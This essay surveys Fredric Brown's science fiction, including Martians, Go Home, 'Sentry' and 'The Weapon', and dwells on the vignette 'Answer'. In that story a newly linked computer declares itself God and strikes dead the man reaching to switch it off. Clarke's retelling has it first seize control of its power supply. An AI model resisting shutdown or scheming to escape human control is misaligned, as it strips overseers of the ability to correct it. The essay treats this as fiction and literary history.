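Luke Deveraux, the hero of *Martians, Go Home*, is a science-fiction writer with no ideas. In March 1964 he is drunk in a desert cabin, and his wife is divorcing him. He has just begun to consider a story about Martians when a little green man knocks at the door, calls him Mack and insults him. A billion more have arrived, one for every three people on Earth according to the cover copy quoted in Schlock Value's *Martians, Go Home*.

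These Martians can appear and vanish wherever they like, and they can see through solid objects. Hands and bullets pass through them, so nobody can hurt them, and they cannot touch anyone either. They can only watch and talk, so they heckle plays, interrupt speeches, read out government secrets and give honeymooning couples a running commentary.

The Martians in *Martians, Go Home* do more damage than an armed invasion would. People can hide from armed invaders or organize against them, and behind the lines they can carry on with much of their ordinary lives. But much of ordinary life depends on keeping some things private or unsaid. Governments need to keep their plans secret, actors need the audience to play along, and most marriages need privacy and a little tact. The Martians make all of this impossible everywhere at once, and they can't be shot. Most human activity stops, and large numbers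 of people go mad. Luke's madness helps him because he can no longer see or hear the Martians, so his doctors can't agree on whether he needs a cure.

Then the Martians leave, as suddenly as they came, and several people could claim the credit. The head of the United Nations has appealed to them, a janitor in Chicago has switched on a machine he built to drive them away, and a witch doctor in Africa has completed a charm. Luke was thinking about Martians when the first one knocked, so he believes he invented them, along with the rest of the universe, and that they left because he stopped imagining them. All this happens at about the same time, so the facts fit all four explanations equally well.

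In a postscript to the book, Brown has his publisher ask him to tell readers which one is right. He answers that Luke is, and the universe exists only in Luke's imagination. But Brown invented Luke, and he asks where that leaves everybody else. Clute reads this as reality dissolving into a "higher, claustrophobic solipsism", which is accurate but makes it sound less funny than it is. The joke is also fair because, as Amazing Stories' *Scide Splitters* (2016) points out, an omniscient narrator tells the story, and the postscript just reveals how he knows everything. It also takes the idea behind *What Mad Universe* further, since Keith can leave the fan's imagination he is stuck in, but Luke can't leave Brown's.

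### The other novels, and whether the stories are better

In *The Lights in the Sky Are Stars* (1953), set at the end of the twentieth century, Congress has cut the money for space travel, and an aging rocketman schemes to get a ship sent to Jupiter. He has falsified his past to help the cause, and the discovery ruins him. Clute thinks the real subject may be the sense of wonder, and observes that Brown disgraces the hero but not his dream of space travel. The novel suggests that Brown took that dream seriously, though he made fun of nearly everything else in science fiction.

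Brown assembled *Rogue in Space* (1957) from two magazine novelettes. It brings together a likable criminal and a living asteroid with godlike powers. In *The Mind Thing* (1961), a stranded alien tries to get home by taking over the minds of people, who die as a result.

Clute does not discuss *Rogue in Space*. He thinks none of the other four novels is negligible, but suggests that the short stories "have proved more successful in the long run." It is hard to dispute that the stories are better known. "Arena" has the anthology and the television episode, and even while warmly recommending *Martians, Go Home*, Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* column acknowledges that readers mainly remember Brown for his stories. The novels still have admirers, including the Amazing Stories reviewer, who considers *What Mad Universe* Brown's finest science fiction. The reviewer had mixed feelings when Brown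 won the Cordwainer Smith Rediscovery Award in 2012, because the award is for writers who have been largely forgotten.

Of Brown's two best-known novels, only *Martians, Go Home* supports Clute on quality. Its premise and final twist would both fit into a few pages, and much of the rest is further examples of Martians being rude. The examples are good, but Brown could have stopped sooner. *What Mad Universe* needs its length. The explanation about Joe Doppelberg is satisfying because it accounts for dozens of details at once, from the sewing machines to Betty's engagement, and Brown had to introduce them all first.

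## The short-short stories and their collections

A short-short is a complete story of about one to three pages, usually built toward a surprise ending. It left Brown no room to pile up examples as he did in *Martians, Go Home*. Editors also called the shortest ones vignettes. Anthony Boucher, in *The Best From Fantasy & Science Fiction*, set the limit for these at 500 words and included two of Brown's "inimitable vinnies", as he called them. The novelist David Drake, introducing a reprint of Brown's "Answer", thought it remarkably difficult to tell a real story at that length and could think of nobody who did it well more often than Brown. Drake had tried to write something similar and failed every time.

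Short-shorts can't have paid well. The pulps offered a cent or two a word, so a 250-word story would have earned five dollars at most. Brown first published many of his in his own books, and sold others to *Galaxy* and to men's magazines such as *Playboy* and *Dude*.

### How Brown built them

Brown usually began with a situation that a reader could grasp in a line or two. He left out one fact, or let the reader assume something false, and revealed the truth in the last line. In "Naturally" (1954), a student who is about to fail geometry summons a demon for help and explains how bad he is at the subject. The demon agrees and walks out of the magic figure on the floor, because the student has drawn a six-pointed star instead of a five-pointed one. Brown hides only the shape of the star, and the student's weakness in geometry has already given the reader a good reason to expect a mistake. Guillermo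 del Toro made a short film of the story in 1987.

"Knock" (1948) opens with the sentence "The last man on Earth sat alone in a room." In the next sentence, there is a knock at the door. These two sentences are already a complete horror story, though Brown leaves the reader to imagine what could be knocking when everyone else is dead. He then spends several pages explaining the knock away. Bustle's *This One Page Fredric Brown Story From 1950* says the person at the door is "(naturally)" the last woman on Earth. The opening is accurate, since "man" can mean a human being or a male one, but readers assume the wrong meaning. The longer story is clever but much less frightening. The *Locus* index of science fiction lists "Knock" both as a story and as an extract, so somebody has probably reprinted the opening by itself.

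In "Sentry" (1954), which is about 320 words long, a cold and muddy infantryman holds a position fifty thousand light-years from home. The sun is blue and he weighs twice what he is used to. He grumbles that pilots have the fancy weapons while foot soldiers still have to take the ground. He describes the enemy as hideous monsters and the only other intelligent race in the galaxy. He shoots one crawling toward him and reflects that he has never got used to how they look, with only two arms and two legs, white skin and no scales.

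The soldier's grumbling could come from any war film, so readers assume he is human, although Brown never says so. The ending depends on the seemingly incidental remark about the only *other* intelligent race. If the galaxy has two intelligent races and the corpse is human, the soldier must belong to the other.

Ten years earlier, in "Arena", Brown had expected readers to find an alien loathsome and to be glad when the hero killed it. In "Sentry" he uses the same disgust against them. Umberto Eco, who remembered the title as "Sentinel", called it "one of the finest short stories produced by contemporary science fiction" and discussed it in his book *On Ugliness* to show that ugliness depends on who is looking. Scott Danielson, who recorded "Sentry" for the website SFFaudio, suggests that stories like it may work as a vaccine against ways of thinking that lead to harm. That is a lot to expect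 from a 320-word story, but it does make readers share the soldier's revulsion before they find out that he feels it toward them, which a lecture on prejudice couldn't easily do.

### "Answer"

"Answer" first appeared in Brown's collection *Angels and Spaceships* (1954). It is about 250 words long, though Schlock Value's *"Answer" by Fredric Brown* (2017) gives a count of 150.

Dwar Ev uses gold to solder the final connection of a machine while a dozen television cameras broadcast the ceremony across the universe. He goes to a switch that will link the giant computers of all ninety-six billion inhabited planets into one machine with all the knowledge of all the galaxies. His colleague Dwar Reyn speaks to the trillions watching and then tells him, "Now, Dwar Ev." Ev throws the switch. A loud hum follows, and lights flash and settle along miles of panel.

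Ev offers Reyn the honor of asking the first question. Reyn asks whether there is a God, a question no single computer has been able to answer. The machine replies without hesitation, "Yes, now there is a God." Ev, suddenly afraid, jumps for the switch. A bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

The word "now" in the machine's reply means that there was no God until a moment ago, and since the machine is the only new thing in the universe, it must be that God. Without the word, the reply would simply answer Reyn's question with a fact about the universe. "Now" is also the order Reyn gives to have the switch thrown, so the reply repeats the command that brought the machine into being. No relay clicks before the machine speaks, which suggests that it doesn't have to work out the answer as a computer of 1954 would have.

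The lightning confirms the machine's claim to be God, since a deluded computer could hardly strike a man down from a clear sky. It also fuses the switch, removing the only way to undo the experiment.

Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) has much the same plot as "Answer" and runs to seven or eight pages. A computer works on a question until long after its makers have died, and when it has the answer there is nobody to tell, so it says "Let there be light!" Schlock Value calls Asimov's story fantastic but thinks Brown did it better. The publisher Jim Baen recalled in an afterword to "Answer" that he first thought they were the same story, then decided they only shared a plot. That seems right, since Asimov's story ends in consolation after trillions of years, while Brown's ends in a disaster that takes a few seconds.

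### Whether it was the first

Enthusiasts often treat "Answer" as the first story of a computer that becomes God. *Divine in(ter)vention*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, presents it as the proven source of a legend that computer people had long told without knowing who wrote it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry lists "Answer" first among stories of literally godlike computers, ahead of "The Last Question", but the list is chronological and doesn't claim to be complete. Machines that turned on their makers were already common in the pulps when "Answer" appeared, as in Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926).

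The main evidence that Brown was not first is a recollection by Alwyn Scott, which *Inventing Gods* reproduces from a 2000 book review. Scott remembered a joke that was widely told when the first electronic computers appeared. In it, engineers ask the most powerful machine ever built whether there is a God, and after some minutes it puts out a card reading "There is now." If Scott had the period right, the joke may be older than the story. But he was writing about fifty years later, and people are bad at judging how old a joke is. Even Arthur C. Clarke, who knew that Brown had written "Answer", described the story in 1968 as almost twenty years old, when it was fourteen.

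There was a similar argument on a mailing list in 2002. In a post headed "Yes, *now* there is a god!", the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick corrected a reviewer who had called the story an ancient joke from the days of punch cards. Broderick thought the story might well have been written before punch cards were in routine use. Chuck Kuecker (2002) replied that the US Census had used them in 1890, so we can't tell from a punch card in the joke whether it came before Brown.

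Nobody in these disputes produces a printed version earlier than "Answer", from 1954. That is only modest evidence that Brown invented the idea, since people can tell a joke for years before anyone prints it. Brown bought titles from his friends, and he quite possibly heard this idea over a game of poker.

### A joke without an author

Clarke cited "Answer" in a serious discussion of artificial intelligence, *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968). He predicted that intelligent machines would rapidly improve themselves and leave humans behind, and ended with the story as one possible outcome. He suggested that our role may be to create God instead of worshipping him. He called "Answer" the most famous short science-fiction story of the age and complained that journalists kept rediscovering it without crediting Brown.

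Clarke then retold the story inaccurately. In his version, the computer makes sure that humans no longer control its power supply before it replies. This suits an essay about machines that outthink their builders, but it makes the computer a schemer. Brown's machine answers immediately and does nothing to Ev until he reaches for the switch.

Other people have changed more of the story. The blog post *There is now…* shares a recording of Stephen Hawking telling it, and in the post's summary the lightning fuses the power cord. Andrew Tobias, in *Does God Exist*, has the scientists add all the personal computers on the Internet, then the chips in the world's watches and carburetors, and leaves out the lightning. These versions drop the planets, the ceremony and Dwar Ev, but all of them keep the word "now". Most also move it to the end of the reply, as a punch line. Even Schlock Value, reviewing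 the story from a printed anthology, gives the reply as "There is now!"

*Divine in(ter)vention* has a good explanation for how Brown lost the credit: his story was so short that people could tell it as a joke. The post also calls a scene in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* "unquestionably a parody" of Brown. In that scene, philosophers worry that a giant computer will put them out of work by handing over God's phone number. The scene resembles "Answer", but the post offers no evidence that Adams had read it.

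Writers on AI who name Brown tend to use the story as a parable. Kyle Silfer, in *Deus Est Machina*, connects it with the singularity, the moment when, in Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, machine intelligence transforms human life. Silfer adds that the project may end well, depending on your attitude toward machine rule. Calum Chace (2013), a professional speaker on AI, has the complete text on his website.

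On 27 September 2026 the Italian newspaper *il Giornale* printed the story as *Quando l'uomo chiese al super elaboratore*, in a translation by ChatGPT. The translation renders "now" as *ora* in both places, so the reply still echoes Reyn's order. It adds that Reyn speaks in a firm voice, and it says that no computer at all has been able to answer the question, where Brown wrote no *single* computer. The newspaper described the story as unpublished in Italy, but Author Wars' *Answer* lists Italian versions from 1961 and 1965, both called "La risposta".

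### What Brown thought

Nobody writing about Brown seems to have found a statement by him about real computers, so any account of his opinion of them is a guess. His fiction doesn't show a consistent view. The Linotype in "Etaoin Shrdlu" bullies its owner until it reads about Buddhism, while Mekky, the artificial brain in *What Mad Universe*, is wise and helpful. Brown seems to have used whatever kind of machine the plot needed.

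Brown argued openly about dangerous inventions in "The Weapon" (1951). Dr. James Graham, a leading scientist on a project to build an ultimate weapon, is at home with his fifteen-year-old son Harry, who has the mind of a four-year-old. A stranger named Niemand (German for "nobody") comes to the door and tells Graham that his work threatens human survival. Harry interrupts to ask for *Chicken Little*, and Niemand says he hopes Chicken Little will always be wrong about the sky falling.

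Graham has heard the arguments before. He says he is only a scientist and the weapon is a by-product of advancing science. When Niemand asks whether humanity is ready for it, Graham won't discuss the matter. Niemand asks for the drink he refused earlier, and while Graham is in the kitchen, he gives Harry a present. Graham finds it after Niemand leaves and takes it from Harry with shaking hands. He thinks that "only a madman would give a loaded revolver to an idiot."

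Graham means Niemand, but the sentence describes Graham's own work just as well. It ends the story very effectively, though the argument is lopsided. Graham never offers the obvious defense for a weapons scientist in 1951, that the other side will build the weapon anyway. Niemand is also an odd advocate for caution, since he has just risked the life of a child he appeared to like.

Nobody in "Answer" argues for caution, and the builders don't seem immature, since they have persuaded ninety-six billion planets to cooperate. Readers can reasonably take the story as a warning about powerful machines, but Brown gives no reason why Ev should have known better and leaves them to supply the moral.

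Brown's own opinion on Reyn's question is much clearer. In "It's Only Everything", an essay published in the magazine *Goliard* in April 1965, he described a young Jehovah's Witness who visited while Brown was hung over and in his pajamas. The young man reminded Brown of himself. According to CrimeReads, Brown had once promised God he would become a missionary if his mother recovered from cancer. She died, and he decided that Christianity, except for some of its ethics, "was a mess of crap." He remembered feeling relieved to admit that he was an atheist. The essay's dates are unreliable, but there is little reason to doubt his atheism.

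"Answer" works well as an atheist's joke. If God exists only *now*, everyone who prayed before Ev threw the switch prayed to nobody. Brown published the essay eleven years after the story and, as far as anyone has reported, never connected the two. A believer could also read "Answer" as a story about people who build an idol and get what they deserve.

### The collections

| Collection | What it holds |
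|---|---|
| *Space on My Hands* (1951) | Nine stories, all but one from magazines, including "Knock" |
| *Angels and Spaceships* (1954) | Eight magazine stories and nine new ones, mostly vignettes, including "Answer" |
| *Honeymoon in Hell* (1958) | Stories of various lengths, including "The Weapon" and "Sentry" |
| *Nightmares and Geezenstacks* (1961) | 47 pieces, 38 of them vignettes |
| *From These Ashes* (2001) | All his short science fiction, in 693 pages |

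*Angels and Spaceships* has the best arrangement for reading short-shorts. It opens with a new short-short and alternates the new ones with longer magazine stories, so "Answer" comes just before "Etaoin Shrdlu". *Nightmares and Geezenstacks* fits 47 pieces into 137 pages. Duane Swierczynski, writing for Thrilling Detective, challenges anybody to guess a Brown ending, but most people who read ten of these pieces in an evening will at least be looking for the trick. Swierczynski prefers to read Brown a little at a time, which is a good way to read this book.

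The usual objection to the vignettes is that many are only jokes. John Clute, in SF Encyclopedia, describes them as building to sudden joke endings "whose ironies are often cruel". "Nightmare in Yellow" is a fair example. A man murders his wife on his birthday, carries her body into their dark house, and finds that she has arranged a surprise party. It is neat and nasty, and there isn't much reason to read it twice. "The End", which closes *Nightmares and Geezenstacks*, is a good stunt about a machine that makes time run backward. When the inventor pushes the button, the words of the story repeat in reverse order back to the beginning.

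"Sentry" is also a joke by this description, but it improves on a second reading. The soldier is still cold and far from home once you know what he is, and it is uncomfortable to feel sorry for him as he shoots a human being. Clute finds "sudden flushes of humane emotion" in many of Brown's short stories, and even "Sentry" has some. The objection applies to many of the 38 vignettes, but the best ones do more than surprise the reader.

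In *Danse Macabre* (1981), his survey of horror, Stephen King listed *Nightmares and Geezenstacks* among about a hundred influential books and marked it as particularly important.

In 2026, fourteen years after receiving the Cordwainer Smith Rediscovery Award, Brown entered the First Fandom Hall of Fame, which Clute takes as a sign that people still remember him. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *First Fandom Hall of Fame Award* page, the award recognizes service to science fiction by people who were active in its fan community at the time of the first World Science Fiction Convention in 1939. Four other people entered with Brown, and the hall has admitted writers as famous as Edgar Rice Burroughs decades after their deaths. Brown's induction is therefore a better sign of what long-standing fans value than of how many people still read him.
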